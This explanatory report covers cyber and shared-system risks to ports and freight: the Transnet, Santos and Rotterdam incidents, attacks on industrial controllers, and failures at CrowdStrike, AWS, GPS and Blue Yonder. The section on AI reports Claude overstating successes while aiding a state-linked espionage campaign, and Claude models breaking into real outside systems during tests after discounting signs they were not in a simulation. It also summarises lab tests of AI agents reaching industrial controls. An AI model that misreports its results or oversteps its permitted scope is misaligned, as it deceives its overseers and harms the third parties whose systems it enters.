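### A theft that became a shutdown in the retelling

The Port of Rotterdam, Europe's largest port, said that attackers took staff data in the autumn of 2026 while ships moved normally. Greig (2026), in *South Africa port operator declares Force Majeure after cyberattack*, nevertheless wrote that the largest ports in Europe and South America had had cyber incidents "that prompted operational shutdowns".

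The port's account is much more likely to be right. A port has an interest in playing down an attack, but shipping lines would have noticed a halt at Europe's largest port within hours. Some of Rotterdam's container terminals did stop work on 6 and 7 December, but the cause was the hydrogen pipeline fire.

The phrase is also too strong for Santos, the South American port, where ships kept moving throughout. Someone counting stoppages from Greig's article would find three in a few weeks, but only Transnet's terminals had stopped.

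### Why Santos kept moving

Santos, in Brazil, is Latin America's largest port. In 2026, its port authority lost far more of its software than Transnet had, and for much longer. The disruption began on 6 November. The Maritime Executive's *Cyber Incident Disrupts IT Systems at Port of Santos for Weeks* (2026) reported that an intruder had erased data on the authority's servers. The authority lost the systems it used to control entry to secure areas, send bills, book truck visits and manage documents.

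Staff did much of this work on paper. The authority posted two guards at every entrance, and they checked every person and vehicle instead of checking at random as before. Anyone wanting to visit certain restricted areas had to send the security office a request explaining why. Customers could still file their port paperwork through Porto Sem Papel, a federal government system that the attack did not reach, according to Jeronymo (2026) in *Porto de Santos*.

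The authority said that port operations were continuing and that there was no risk of a stoppage. *Porto de Santos diz que recuperou 70% de cópias de arquivos* (2026), published by C-Level Folha, the business site of the newspaper Folha de S.Paulo, reported that companies working in the port said extra security checks had slowed loading and unloading. The companies also had to schedule routes, register arrivals and prepare bills by hand. These accounts can both be true, since a port can slow down without stopping. The Maritime Executive's statement that physical operations were unaffected probably understates the disruption, though nobody has published figures showing how much the port slowed.

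Accounts differ on whether the attack caused the power failure. On 10 November Jeronymo reported that the attack had cut the power and internet in the port's administrative area. The Maritime Executive later reported that an electrical failure had shut down the data centres and that the ransomware appeared after staff restarted the servers. C-Level Folha's *Porto de Santos restabeleceu apenas 40% dos sistemas após ataque hacker* (2026) also begins with an electrical problem, describing lights flickering at the authority's headquarters at 8:03 am. If the attackers cut the electricity, they had reached physical equipment, which would make this a more serious attack. The later accounts are probably better informed, but they do not rule out that the attackers cut the power.

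Local firms believe the attackers held data to ransom, but the authority denies this. The federal police opened an inquiry on 10 November and had not named a culprit or motive by 1 December, according to The Brazilian Report's *The Santos port hack shows where Brazil's cyber defenses run out* (2026).

The Santos port authority recovered its files sooner than its systems. Yamakami (2026) reported in *Ataque hacker afeta sistemas da Autoridade Portuária de Santos* that internet and telephone service returned after three days. By 12 November the authority had recovered about 70% of its backup files, and it expected its website and other systems to be working that day. The truck booking system was back by 24 November, but on 29 November only 40% of the authority's systems were running. Recovered files are of little use until engineers have rebuilt the programs that read them. On 7 December, 31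 days after the attack, some systems were still unavailable, according to Jornal de Brasília's *Porto de Santos recupera acesso a áreas de segurança após ataque* (2026).

The port could carry on like this for a month because private companies run the container terminals, and each has its own terminal operating system. Brazil's container terminal association told C-Level Folha that these systems exchange data automatically with the port authority's system but can work without it. The terminals could still find their containers. They lost services around the terminals, but people could replace most of these with guards, paper and mobile phones.

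Durban is an even better comparison, because the same terminal went through two attacks under different management. In 2021 Transnet ran Durban's Pier 2 itself, and the terminal took time to recover, as the others did. International Container Terminal Services Inc. (ICTSI), a Philippine company, has since taken over management in a joint venture with Transnet, and the terminal is now called Durban Gateway. It has standalone systems, and it kept working in December 2026 when Transnet's other container terminals stopped.

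Durban Gateway is also Durban's largest terminal. Pier 2 handled 72% of Durban's cargo and 46% of South Africa's port traffic, according to NTU's *Filipino operator secures Durban container terminal deal* (2025). These shares appear to refer to containers, since Durban handles 60% of national container traffic and 72% of that is 43%, close to the reported 46%. If the shares still held a year later, separate systems kept nearly half of the country's container traffic out of the shutdown.

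The terminal may not have escaped the attack completely. Munks (2026), in *Inside the Transnet hack*, writes that it "avoided the worst" of the attack, and the article's headline says that it dodged the bullet "(almost)". A terminal with separate software can still share roads and a harbour entrance with the terminals that were attacked. UNCTAD found that in 2021 private terminals outside the attack still became congested.

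The table compares the attacks. Recovery times run from the start of each attack unless the entry says otherwise.

| Attack | What happened to the systems | Effect on cargo | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maersk, June 2017 | Malware destroyed data across the group | Some terminals stopped; group volumes fell about 20% | About 10 days to rebuild |
| Transnet, July 2021 | Attackers disabled Navis and other systems, reportedly with ransomware | Container terminals stopped or used paper | 5 days in Durban, longer elsewhere |
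| Nagoya, July 2023 | Ransomware disabled the shared terminal system | Five terminals stopped; about 20,000 containers affected | About 2.5 days |
| DP World Australia, November 2023 | Company disconnected its network; intruder had copied staff data | Trucks stopped at four ports; 30,137 containers waiting | Just under 3 days to reopen, then 7 to clear the backlog |
| Rotterdam, autumn 2026 | Attackers took staff data | None, according to the port | No cargo operations to restore |
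| Santos, November 2026 | Intruder erased port authority data | Slower loading and unloading, but no stoppage | Some systems still down after 31 days |
| Transnet, December 2026 | Company switched off Navis | Five container terminals stopped | First terminal in under 3 days; about 70% of capacity after 4 |

Of the attacks that disrupted cargo, the one with the longest computer outage disrupted it least. The Rotterdam theft did not disrupt cargo at all. The time a port takes to restore "its systems" is therefore a poor guide to the disruption, and whether those systems included the terminal operating system is a better one. Costs are also hard to compare. Maersk's figure covers its worldwide shipping business as well as its terminals, so dividing it by ten days would not give the cost of closing a port for a day.

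### Whether AI or automation played a part

No public account traces the start of any of these attacks to an AI component. The systems known to have failed were older kinds of software, such as directories, billing programs and terminal operating systems. The Maritime Executive blames a general rise in attacks on attackers' use of AI-enabled hacking tools, but the article gives no evidence that such tools were used at Santos.

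This evidence is weaker than it sounds, especially for the 2026 cases. Noëlle Van der Waag-Cowling, a cybersecurity researcher at Stellenbosch University, told the Associated Press that only forensic analysis could show how the attackers got into Transnet and what they wanted. There are also only six cases. Even if 39% of all such attacks started in AI components, six in a row with no AI origin would still happen about one time in 20. Ports also had little AI to attack for much of the period, so the past record is a poor guide to terminals that are adding it now.

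The more automated sites were not clearly shut for longer. One of Nagoya's five terminals uses driverless vehicles, and it reopened on the same day as the others. DP World's Brisbane terminal has automated stacking cranes, and it reopened on the same morning as the company's less automated terminals. Transnet's terminals also stopped, although people drive their cranes and yard vehicles.

Equally long closures in these comparisons do not show that automation makes no difference, because terminals that depend on the same software will tend to reopen together whatever machines they use. Any difference would show up in how much cargo each terminal moved before the software came back. A crane driver can follow paper instructions, whereas a driverless crane can keep working only if its design lets someone take over the controls. Automated terminals therefore probably do worse during an outage,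 but none of these cases includes the container counts needed to confirm this.

More cases would help only if operators described them in detail. Six disruptions in nine years, or seven with North Carolina Ports in 2026, cannot be the full number, because an attack that a terminal contains in an hour seldom makes the news. Reva gives two reasons why even Transnet's large stoppage in 2021 produced few details: governments treat attacks on ports as national security matters, and companies fear for their reputation and may face claims from customers. The second reason applies most strongly to operators that made serious mistakes, so the failures most worth studying may be the least publicly documented.

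## Attacks on industrial machinery, and what AI changes for attackers and defenders

The cyberattacks that stopped ports between 2017 and 2026 are not known to have damaged any cranes. An attack on the controllers that move the machinery could wreck equipment and injure people, but no container terminal has publicly confirmed one. The evidence about such attacks comes from power stations, waterworks, pipelines and ships, which use the same kinds of controller.

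### Losing view, control or safety

Suppose a yard crane is lifting the container of kettles while its operator watches a screen in a control room. An attack on the crane's industrial control system could do three kinds of harm:

- **Loss of view:** the operator cannot tell what the crane is doing, because the screen has gone blank or displays false readings.
- **Loss of control:** the operator cannot make the crane lift, lower or stop.
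- **Loss of safety:** the protective system no longer works. This system has its own sensors and overrides the main controller if, for example, the load is too heavy.

Loss of view and loss of control usually stop work, because a careful operator halts a machine they can't see or steer. For the cargo, this is not much worse than a failed terminal operating system. Loss of safety may have no effect for months, and staff may not notice it until something else goes wrong and the safety system fails to stop the hoist.

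All of these are harder to cause than locked office computers. Most offices use the same few operating systems, so one malicious program can work at thousands of companies, even if the attacker doesn't know what those companies do. Controllers come from many manufacturers, and engineers program each one for its own machine.

Blanking an operator's screen is probably the easiest attack, because the screens often run on ordinary computers, but staff can walk over and look at the machine. To fake readings convincingly, an attacker must know what normal ones look like. Loss of control lasts only until someone reaches a hand switch, if the machine has one. Safety systems are the hardest target. Engineers keep them separate from the main controls and design them to stop the machine when they detect a fault in themselves, so a clumsy attack is more likely to halt a plant than to endanger it.

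Money may also explain why investigators have linked most of the serious attacks on machinery to governments. A criminal gang can charge a company for the return of its files, but it can profit from attacking a crane only if the owner pays to prevent the damage.

### What attackers had managed by 2021

Stuxnet, malicious software discovered in 2010, damaged centrifuges at Iran's Natanz uranium enrichment plant while the operators' screens showed normal readings. The Institute for Science and International Security, a research group in Washington, estimated that it broke about 1,000 centrifuges. Stuxnet is still the clearest case of loss of view through false readings. Its makers had evidently studied the Natanz plant in great detail.

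In December 2015, attackers cut the power to about 225,000 customers of three Ukrainian electricity companies for up to six hours. Operators could no longer control the substations remotely, so crews drove out and switched the power back on by hand. A second attack, in December 2016, cut off part of Kyiv for about an hour. Joe Slowik of Dragos, an industrial cybersecurity company, later concluded that the attackers had also tried, unsuccessfully, to disable equipment that protects the power lines, and that doing so could have led to lasting damage once the power returned.

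The Triton attack of 2017 reached the safety system of a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia. According to US prosecutors, the malware caused a fault, and the safety system responded by shutting the plant down twice. The attack showed that attackers can get into a safety system and alter it. It did not lead to an accident, and the system's fail-safe design seems to have worked.

The attackers who hit Colonial Pipeline in May 2021 are not known to have touched the pipeline's machinery, although the case often appears on lists of industrial attacks. Their ransomware locked some of the company's office computers, and the company halted its 5,500-mile pipeline to keep the malware from spreading to the controls. The pipeline carries about 45% of the fuel used on the US East Coast, and many filling stations had run dry by the time the company restarted it five days later. The case belongs with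 the later port shutdowns, in which DP World and Transnet also chose to halt their own operations.

### Power stations and waterworks in 2025 and 2026

On 29 December 2025, during cold, snowy weather, attackers damaged control equipment at more than 30 wind and solar farms in Poland. According to the *Energy Sector Incident Report* (2026) from CERT Polska, the country's national computer emergency team, the grid operator could no longer control the sites remotely, but they kept generating electricity. The US notice *Poland Energy Sector Cyber Incident Highlights OT and ICS Security Gaps* classes this as a loss of both view and control. The attackers also tried to destroy data at a plant that heats the homes of almost half a million customers, but security software blocked them.

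A smaller heat and power plant fared worse. CERT Polska's *Follow-Up Report of the December 2025 Energy Sector Incident* (2026) revealed in August that attackers had shut down its steam turbine and process water treatment system. Staff reacted quickly, the outage was short, and the 50,000 residents who depend on the plant kept their heating. This attack had the greatest physical effect of any in the campaign, yet the public did not learn of it for seven months. Counts of industrial attacks are likely to be too low for the same reason that counts of port attacks are.

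In July 2026 a cyberattack shut down a small British power plant for four days, according to sources of The Telegraph, which blamed hackers linked to Iran. The energy minister, Michael Shanks, confirmed that an incident affected a "small-scale energy generator", but *Iran-linked hackers shut down a UK power plant for four days* (Stan, 2026) notes that the government has not formally blamed anyone. *Suspected Iran-linked attack knocked UK power plant offline for days* (Zorz, 2026) reports that the national power supply did not noticeably suffer. The outage lasted longer than DP World's closure in Australia, but hardly anyone noticed it because a national grid can easily replace one small generator.

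The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) saw attackers target more than 100 internet-exposed water systems in the United States that month, according to SecureWorld's *Over 100 U.S. Water Utilities Targeted in July Alone, CISA Confirms* (2026). More than 30 of them were in Minnesota, according to Associated Press' *Cyberattacks on Minnesota water systems investigated as officials warn about Iranian hackers* (2026). By early August, at least a dozen states had reported attacks, according to CBS News' *At least 12 states report cyberattacks on water systems*, and officials suspected hackers backed by Iran.

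Not every targeted utility lost service. *Malicious Cyber Actors Targeting Water and Wastewater Sector Internet-Facing Programmable Logic Controllers* (2026), a public warning from the Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), explains that the damage depended partly on whether a controller only monitored equipment or also commanded it, and on whether staff could work by hand. Some utilities lost pressure, which can let untreated groundwater seep into pipes, and some had flooding. CISA (2026) reported boil-water notices and long periods of manual operation.

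These attacks weaken the idea that complexity protects machinery. Locking an operator out of a pump takes far less knowledge of the plant than Stuxnet's makers needed. The FBI and EPA also noted that outside contractors had set up similar equipment for several victims, so an attacker who succeeded at one site could succeed at others.

The attack closest to freight was on refrigeration. NPR's *The U.S. government is investigating Iranian ties* (2026) reports that US officials and cybersecurity experts blame Iranian hackers for attacks on cooling systems that spoiled food at grocery stores on US military bases and across Europe, as recently as early November. A delayed container of kettles keeps nearly all its value, but meat that has warmed up is worthless however quickly engineers restore cooling.

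### Tankers

In November 2026, NPR's sources said US intelligence suggested that hackers had recently got into the computers of up to 50 commercial ships. The Wall Street Journal reported the story first, and Reuters' *U.S. Probes Suspected Iranian Cyberattacks on Up to 50 Ships, WSJ Reports* (2026) described the targets as energy tankers. The estimate counts ships with compromised computers, and most of those ships may never have lost the use of any machinery.

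US authorities had inspected two of the ships by then. A team from the Coast Guard and the FBI boarded one in the Gulf of Mexico on 21 August, and officers boarded the other on 24 August. The FBI referred to compromised networks on both ships, but the Coast Guard mentioned only the first boarding. MarineLink's *U.S. Bound Tankers Hacked, says USCG* (2026) reported that neither agency would explain the discrepancy.

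The maritime security firm Dryad Global identified one of the ships as the VL Prosperity, a Liberian-flagged tanker. Greig (2026), in *Coast Guard, FBI boarded tanker after attack by ‘foreign cyber actors’*, cites Mehr, a news outlet backed by the Iranian government, which said the ship lost communications for 30 hours after an attack in the Strait of Gibraltar on 7 August. Mehr also quoted a crew member who said the attackers had raised the engine's speed and disabled a fuel and oil tank.

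The lost communications are believable, since a US official told NPR that at least one ship had suffered an extended blackout. The claim about the engine is much weaker because it rests on one unnamed person, quoted by an outlet whose government had an interest in making the attack look powerful. The Coast Guard also said it had no reports of disrupted operations or danger to crews.

Even so, the official told NPR that the intruders had reached the networks that control machinery and could have affected propulsion, steering, navigation and cargo handling, but gave no example of them doing so. If the account is right, the attackers had a chance to make a crew lose control of a moving ship and either chose not to or didn't know how.

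If such an attack disabled a tanker's steering in a narrow channel, the ship could block other traffic, as the Ever Given did by accident in the Suez Canal. The attacker would have to time the attack well, and the crew would have to fail to regain control.

Threats can also delay ships without any damage, because inspections take time even when they find nothing. *US Coast Guard investigates wave of cyberattacks and bomb threats* (Udinmwen, 2026) reported in December that tankers had received bomb threats as well, and that the Coast Guard was boarding ships before they reached port. US officials had not proved that Iran was responsible.

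### What attackers have done with AI

In November 2025 Anthropic said that a group it linked to the Chinese government had used its Claude model to attack about 30 organisations. In *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign*, Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80–90% of the work. The attackers got into only a few of the organisations, and Claude sometimes reported successes that had not happened. The campaign aimed to steal information, so it is weak evidence about attacks on machinery.

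Between December 2025 and February 2026, an unknown attacker broke into several Mexican government organisations with the help of Claude and OpenAI's GPT models. Dragos' *AI in the Breach* covers one victim, a municipal water and drainage utility, where the attacker used Claude for most of the technical work. The attacker used AI to identify the utility's industrial systems, then tried to break into them. The attempt failed, according to Cybersecurity Dive, although the wider campaign compromised thousands of servers. Cybersecurity Dive also reported that the attacker broke into several of the organisations by hand, so AI was not essential to every break-in.

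In August 2026 the US National Security Agency, the FBI and other agencies warned that attackers were using AI-written programs against a widely used family of industrial controllers. Greig (2026), in *NSA, FBI warns of hackers using AI-generated tools in attacks*, quotes them as calling this "an active threat". The agencies described scouting and preparation, with no damage yet.

Attackers have used AI for much of the work in real break-ins to office networks, but none of these reports confirms that AI-assisted attackers took control of machinery. The attacks that stopped machinery, in Poland and at the US waterworks, have no publicly confirmed link to AI. CERT Polska describes the attack on the wind and solar farms as partly automated, but that need not involve AI, since ordinary scripts can also start at a set time.

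### What tests add

Experiments suggest that AI can do more to machinery than attackers have so far used it to do. Booz Allen, a US consulting firm and defence contractor, tested AI agents in eight scenarios in an isolated laboratory, on industrial equipment that was new to them. *AI Agents Navigate Unfamiliar OT Systems and Move Equipment in Minutes* (Townsend, 2026) reports that the agents met every objective and adapted when something blocked them. In one case they got from the edge of the network to the industrial controls in just over 16 minutes. *Frontier AI helps exploit flaws in tests using key industrial devices* (Jones, 2026) covers an earlier report, which found that Claude could help attackers plan attacks on controllers of the kind used by water utilities.

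Booz Allen sells cybersecurity services, so alarming results are good for its business. A laboratory is also likely to be smaller and tidier than a port where four generations of equipment share a network. Still, if the agents in the test could move equipment they had never seen before, unfamiliarity alone is not much protection.

AI models have also broken into real systems without anyone asking them to. Between July and September 2026, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which Claude models got into outside systems during cybersecurity tests. Testers had told the models they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected the models to the internet. The company concluded in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and pursued their tasks recklessly. It found no attempt at concealment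 in the four cases.

A crane owner could face a break-in even if nobody wants to harm the port. A tester's mistake could be enough if a model can get into the port's systems and treats them as part of an exercise. None of the four incidents is known to have involved industrial machinery.

Companies that run AI models on their own computers can refuse dangerous requests and ban users, but they cannot do this with open-weight models, which anyone can download and run privately. Epoch AI, a research group, estimated that open-weight models trail the best closed ones in cybersecurity by six to seven months (*Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, 2026). An ability that a company can restrict today may therefore be freely available in about half a year. The gap is an average across tests and may be longer for industrial equipment, because models have less public material about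 it to learn from.

### What AI gives defenders

Defenders can use the same abilities to find flaws before attackers do. In a competition that DARPA, the US defence research agency, concluded in August 2025, automated systems searched large programs for flaws that the organisers had planted. They found 54 and repaired 43, and also found 18 real flaws. The average cost was about $152 a task. Models have improved a lot since then, so current systems would probably find and repair more.

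A machine-checked proof can show that a program has no flaws left that violate one stated property, which finding flaws one at a time cannot do. The proof is a mathematical argument that the program behaves in a certain way for every input the proof covers, and another program checks each step. Such proofs used to take years of expert work. The proof for seL4, the core of an operating system, took 20 person-years.

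In October 2026 Anthropic and its partner Theorem announced that Claude had written proofs of security properties for 123 open-source software libraries (code that many programs reuse). In some cases Claude first had to repair flaws it found. *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes, for example, a library for a type of computer chip and a proof that certain test programs built with it cannot crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size.

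That is a big advance, but only a small part of it applies to cranes so far. The proofs cover libraries whose code is public, and makers of industrial controllers usually keep their code secret. A proof also covers only the property it states. Even a controller with perfect code will lower a hoist if an intruder sends it a valid command.

Stopping many of the attacks of 2026 did not require anything as advanced as a proof. The US official told NPR that the tanker attacks were "not sophisticated" and thought basic maintenance would have prevented them. CISA's main advice to water utilities was to take their controllers off the public internet. AI might help a port find equipment it has forgotten is exposed, which may well prevent more attacks than proving theorems would.

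### Whether attacks on machinery will become common

Those who expect many more attacks argue that AI removes the need for rare skills. *How AI Is Transforming OT Security, Critical Infrastructure Threats* (Alspach, 2026) cites experts who say that the specialist knowledge and effort needed to attack industrial systems often deter hackers, and that AI is lowering this barrier. Sceptics reply that every site is different, so an attacker has to learn which signal moves which machine and what the process can tolerate.

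An attacker needs little knowledge of a system to stop a pump or blank a screen, as the water attacks showed, but a great deal to destroy particular machines without the operators noticing. At the large Polish heating plant, the attackers had spent a long time inside the network, stealing information about how it operated. AI models can read stolen manuals and diagrams much faster than people, so they might shorten that work. But some knowledge isn't written down, such as which crane has a sticking brake.

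Slow repairs make the problem worse for owners of machinery. An office computer can install an update overnight, but a port may have to stop a crane to update its controller and then test it before it lifts anything over people. Suppose an operator does this once a year. If a leading AI model finds a flaw on a random day and the manufacturer issues a fix at once, the fix could wait up to 12 months for the next stop. Epoch AI estimates that open-weight models catch up with leading models in six to seven months. By then, 42–50% of such flaws would still be open. If the operator stopped the crane every three months instead, all of them would be fixed by then.

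This calculation is only rough, since Epoch AI's gap does not measure how long it takes to find a particular flaw. The calculation also assumes that a fix exists. Quay cranes can work for 25 years or more, and manufacturers often stop supporting a controller long before then. The FBI and EPA warn that attackers routinely target such unsupported equipment. If AI reveals a flaw in it to the owner, nobody will fix the flaw, so the owner can only replace the controller or cut it off from other networks.

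Crude attacks that stop machinery at poorly protected sites were already common in 2026, with or without AI, and will probably become more common. Attacks designed to destroy equipment or disable its safety system will probably remain rare for some years, more because few groups want to carry them out than because they are too difficult. But a group's intentions can change much faster than a port can replace its cranes.

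The most exposed freight sites are probably small ones rather than the largest terminals, which can afford security staff. A small cold store with an old controller that a contractor maintains remotely is much more like the waterworks that lost control of their pumps.

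## Single points of failure: software, cloud services and satellite signals shared by many sites

A well-run freight site can stop without anyone attacking it if something it shares with other sites breaks. A single point of failure is a component whose loss stops the whole system, such as a terminal operating system with no working backup. In a common-cause failure, several units fail together because something they share has broken, as when five Transnet terminals lost Navis at once. The shared component can be hard to spot because it may have nothing to do with cargo.

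### Why a second port may not be a backup

Suppose an importer can use either of two ports, and computer problems close each one on 1% of days. If the outages are independent, both ports are closed on 1% of 1% of days, or about one day in 27 years, so the importer can reasonably treat the second port as a backup.

Suppose two ports are each down on 1% of days. If their outages are independent, both are down on 0.01% of days. If a tenth of each port's outages instead come from something both ports use, that shared cause stops both on 0.1% of days, and their other outages coincide by chance on a further 0.008% (0.9% × 0.9%). Both ports are then down on about 0.11% of days, eleven times as often. Each port is still down on only 1% of days, so neither could detect the problem from its own records.

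| Share of each port's outages that come from a common cause | Days on which both ports are down | How often that happens |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.01% | One day in 27 years |
| 1% | 0.02% | One day in 14 years |
| 10% | 0.11% | One day in 2.5 years |
| 50% | 0.50% | One day in 6.5 months |

Reliability engineers call the share in the first column the beta factor. Adding ports does little to offset it. If three ports are each closed one day in a hundred, independent outages would close all three on one day in a million, but a shared cause behind a tenth of their outages would close all three on one day in a thousand.

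Ports do not publish this figure, and customers would struggle to estimate it. Two rival terminals may have different owners, cranes and terminal operating systems but still run the same security program on their office computers.

### A security update that stopped rival terminals

CrowdStrike, a US cybersecurity company, sells Falcon, a program that uses machine learning to detect attacks on Windows computers. On 19 July 2024 the company sent out an update that contained 21 data fields where the program expected 20, and the computers crashed. The cause was an ordinary programming error rather than the machine learning.

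The faulty CrowdStrike update was live for only 78 minutes, according to Computer Weekly's *CrowdStrike blames outage on content configuration update*. Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) estimated that it affected 8.5 million devices, less than 1% of all Windows machines. That percentage understates the risk, because many of the affected machines belonged to large organisations that other people depend on.

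Trouble at Felixstowe, Britain's largest container port, began at 5:40 am, 31 minutes after the update's release, the port told WorldCargo News (2024). Two ECT terminals in Rotterdam, Euromax and Delta, could not load or unload ships, according to SupplyChainBrain's *Worldwide Transportation Chaos After Widespread Software Crash*. Houston kept loading and unloading ships but shut its truck gates for about three and a half hours, and one of the seven container terminals in Los Angeles had problems overnight. Maersk said its affected terminals were working again within a few hours. There is no complete count of the terminals that stopped.

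Felixstowe and Tilbury, on the Thames, both had outages that morning, so Tilbury would have been a poor fallback for an importer who normally used Felixstowe. Both ports use Destin8, a shared system for exchanging cargo messages, which was also down. Southampton would have been a better choice, since DP World's terminal there worked normally. Antwerp and Hamburg also reported no problems. The importer could not have identified the better fallback by comparing the ports' cranes or terminal operating systems.

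The delay to sea freight was small. Windward, a ship-tracking company, initially found no significant shipment delays at the large ports it checked, which is plausible because a delay of a few hours hardly matters in a voyage of several weeks. Air freight fared worse and, according to early reports, would take days or weeks to recover.

Withdrawing the update did not revive computers that had already crashed, and staff had to repair many of them by hand. CrowdStrike's *Executive Summary* (2024) reports that about 99% of the affected program's installations were online again by 29 July, ten days after the update. The company now tests that each such update works on one group of computers before releasing it to the next. If the first group had contained 1% of the 8.5 million devices, about 85,000 would have crashed, provided that someone noticed the fault before the update reached the next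 group.

An operator with two terminals can update one a day before the other. For that day the terminals run different versions, so a faulty update would stop only one of them. The second terminal, however, gets its security fixes a day later.

### When the cloud fails

Many freight companies rent computers and storage from a cloud provider instead of running their own. The largest provider is Amazon Web Services (AWS), which groups its data centres into regions and divides each region into zones, so that a fire or power cut in one zone leaves the others working.

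Late on 19 October 2025, Pacific time, a fault in AWS's Northern Virginia region made DynamoDB, a widely used database service, unreachable. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* explains that three independent copies of a program, each in a different zone, kept the list of internet addresses for the service up to date. One copy fell behind and wrote an old list over a newer one. Another copy then deleted the old list as out of date, which left no addresses. The automation could not repair this, so engineers had to intervene.

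The three copies protected the service against the loss of a building, but not against a flaw in the program they all ran. Having more than one copy made this error possible, because it occurred when two copies interfered with each other.

Engineers restored the addresses in a little over two and a half hours, but the disruption lasted fourteen and a half. The system that manages AWS's servers had fallen so far behind that it became overloaded while catching up, and AWS had no established procedure for recovering it. Servers that were already running kept working. A freight company could therefore lose anywhere from no time to a full working day, depending on which services its software used.

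Amazon's own warehouses run on AWS. GeekWire reported late deliveries and quoted an online post, apparently by a warehouse worker, about standing by for ten hours in case the system came back. Amazon had not confirmed this. In trucking, Pingoru's *AWS Outage* (2025) lists a disruption of 9 hours 41 minutes at Rose Rocket, which makes transport management software. ShipHawk's *Major AWS service outage* (2025) reported intermittent trouble getting prices and shipping labels from some carriers. The number of warehouses and trucks that stood idle is unknown.

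*Service Degradation* (2025), by Toro TMS, another maker of trucking software, reports that text messages to drivers were disrupted because the company's messaging supplier relied on AWS. A haulier would have had to ask what that supplier relied on to learn of the risk beforehand.

A similar earlier outage at Amazon Web Services (AWS) left delivery vans idle because drivers could not get their routes or packages, according to Soper's *Amazon packages pile up as AWS outage spawns delivery havoc* (2021). Failures linked to Google Cloud and the internet company Cloudflare also disrupted tracking and dispatch at project44, a freight-tracking platform, according to FreightCaviar's *Widespread Cloud Outage Disrupts Logistics Platforms* (2025).

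Keeping a backup in a second zone is cheap, but it only works if zones fail one at a time. In March 2026, during the war in Iran, drone strikes disabled two of the three AWS zones in the United Arab Emirates at the same time. TeleGeography's *War in the Middle East, Damaged Data Centers, and Cloud Disruptions* notes that this defeated standard recovery plans. A backup in another region would have survived the strikes, but regions can also depend on shared systems. In October 2025, some customers of an AWS data-analysis service in every region could not run queries for about an hour and a half because their logins depended on a system in Virginia.

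### Satellite positioning

Ships and some port machines use signals from satellites, such as those of the US Global Positioning System (GPS), to find their position. Jamming drowns out the signals, so the receiver shows no position and the crew knows at once. Spoofing replaces them with false signals, which the crew may not notice.

Using several satellite systems protects against interference less than it seems to. Interference typically disrupts GPS and its European, Russian and Chinese counterparts together, according to gov.pl's *When GPS lies* (2026). A ship's instruments can also go wrong together. Kusier (2026) explains in *Satellite navigation interference, intercepts and the shadow fleet* that a false position feeds into the electronic chart, the signal that gives the vessel's position to other ships, and the system that steadies the radar picture. Naval advisers at the Joint Maritime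 Information Center (JMIC) recommend that crews in coastal or congested waters also check their position without electronics.

The worst interference so far came with the war in Iran. Within days of the war's start on 28 February 2026, Lloyd's List had counted 655 affected cargo ships and 1,735 incidents, each typically lasting three to four hours. Windward put the number of affected ships at more than 1,650 on 7 March. Windward's *GPS Jamming Is Now a Mainstream Maritime Threat* estimates 978,000 "events" worldwide in the first quarter, 98% of them in the Gulf. It must be counting much smaller events than Lloyd's List did, so the number of ships is easier to interpret. It is hard to say how much cargo the interference itself delayed, because the fighting was disrupting shipping anyway.

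Interference with satellite signals is milder in the Baltic but persistent. Two monitoring stations on the Polish coast detected it during 11.39% of June 2026, an average of more than two and a half hours a day. That figure includes possible cases, and the more certain ones covered 8.75% of the month. Ships kept sailing, but one that slows down for safety can miss its slot at a terminal and have to wait at anchor.

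Neighbouring ports can lose GPS together, even in a peaceful area. Los Angeles and Long Beach are obvious substitutes for each other, but ships reach both through the same waters. On 29 January 2026, GPS interference spread over more than 100 miles of those approaches, and at least seven ships reported impossible jumps in position. Haley and Goward think a military test was the most likely cause (*GPS Interference Off California Offers Warning for Global Shipping*, 2026). The interference lasted about an hour on a clear night, and all the ships reached port safely.

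Automated machinery on land can cope less well with losing satellite signals than a ship with a trained crew. Chronos Technology (2017), which was testing interference detectors at a large British container port, reported that the port's driverless straddle carriers, which carry containers between their legs, stopped working whenever they lost the signal. The port then had to use a slower manual system. GPS World's *Protecting position in critical operations* relays a US Coast Guard official's account of a GPS disruption that hampered an East Coast terminal for more than seven hours, during which two quay cranes stopped and two others worked poorly.

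Small errors also matter more on land than at sea. GPSPATRON's *GNSS Interference in the Baltic Sea* reports that measured position errors grew from 3–5 metres to over 35 metres, almost the length of three forty-foot containers. A ship in open water can tolerate an error that size, but it is too large for a vehicle that has to find the right container stack.

The existing driverless vehicles at Tuas don't rely on satellite signals because they navigate by radio tags in the ground. At sea, Poland, Germany and four other countries are setting up R-Mode Baltic, which works out a ship's position from radio stations on land. It is less accurate than satellite positioning, but for a backup it matters more that it works without satellites.

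### Attacks on shared suppliers

Shared systems can fail by accident, but attackers can also target them because they serve many customers. Blue Yonder, an American supplier of warehouse and planning software, has more than 3,000 clients, according to teiss' *Ransomware attack on Blue Yonder impacted retailers worldwide including Morrisons and Sainsburys*. On 21 November 2024, ransomware disrupted the computers that Blue Yonder uses to run its software for customers.

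Morrisons, a British supermarket chain, lost its warehouse management system for fresh food and switched to a backup. Logistics Matters' *Blue Yonder responds to ransomware attack* reported that its frozen and long-life goods were unaffected. The backup did not prevent shortages. According to TechRepublic's *Starbucks, Supermarkets Targeted in Ransomware Attack*, one supplier said chilled orders had been cancelled, and Morrisons expected availability of some convenience and wholesale products to fall as low as 60%.

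Sainsbury's had its service back by 26 November, but its rival Morrisons did not announce a full recovery until December, according to Cybersecurity Dive. By 12 December Blue Yonder had restored "a significant majority" of the affected customers. ABC News' *Ransomware attack on software supplier disrupts operations for Starbucks and other retailers* noted that the company would not disclose how many customers were affected, so outsiders cannot tell how many warehouses lost their software.

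Tesco, another client, and the logistics company DHL told reporters they were unaffected, according to teiss' *Major Companies Recover from Blue Yonder Ransomware Attack*. The most likely reason is that the attack hit Blue Yonder's hosting service rather than the software itself, so clients that ran the software elsewhere were not affected. If so, warehouses that use the same product do not necessarily share this risk.

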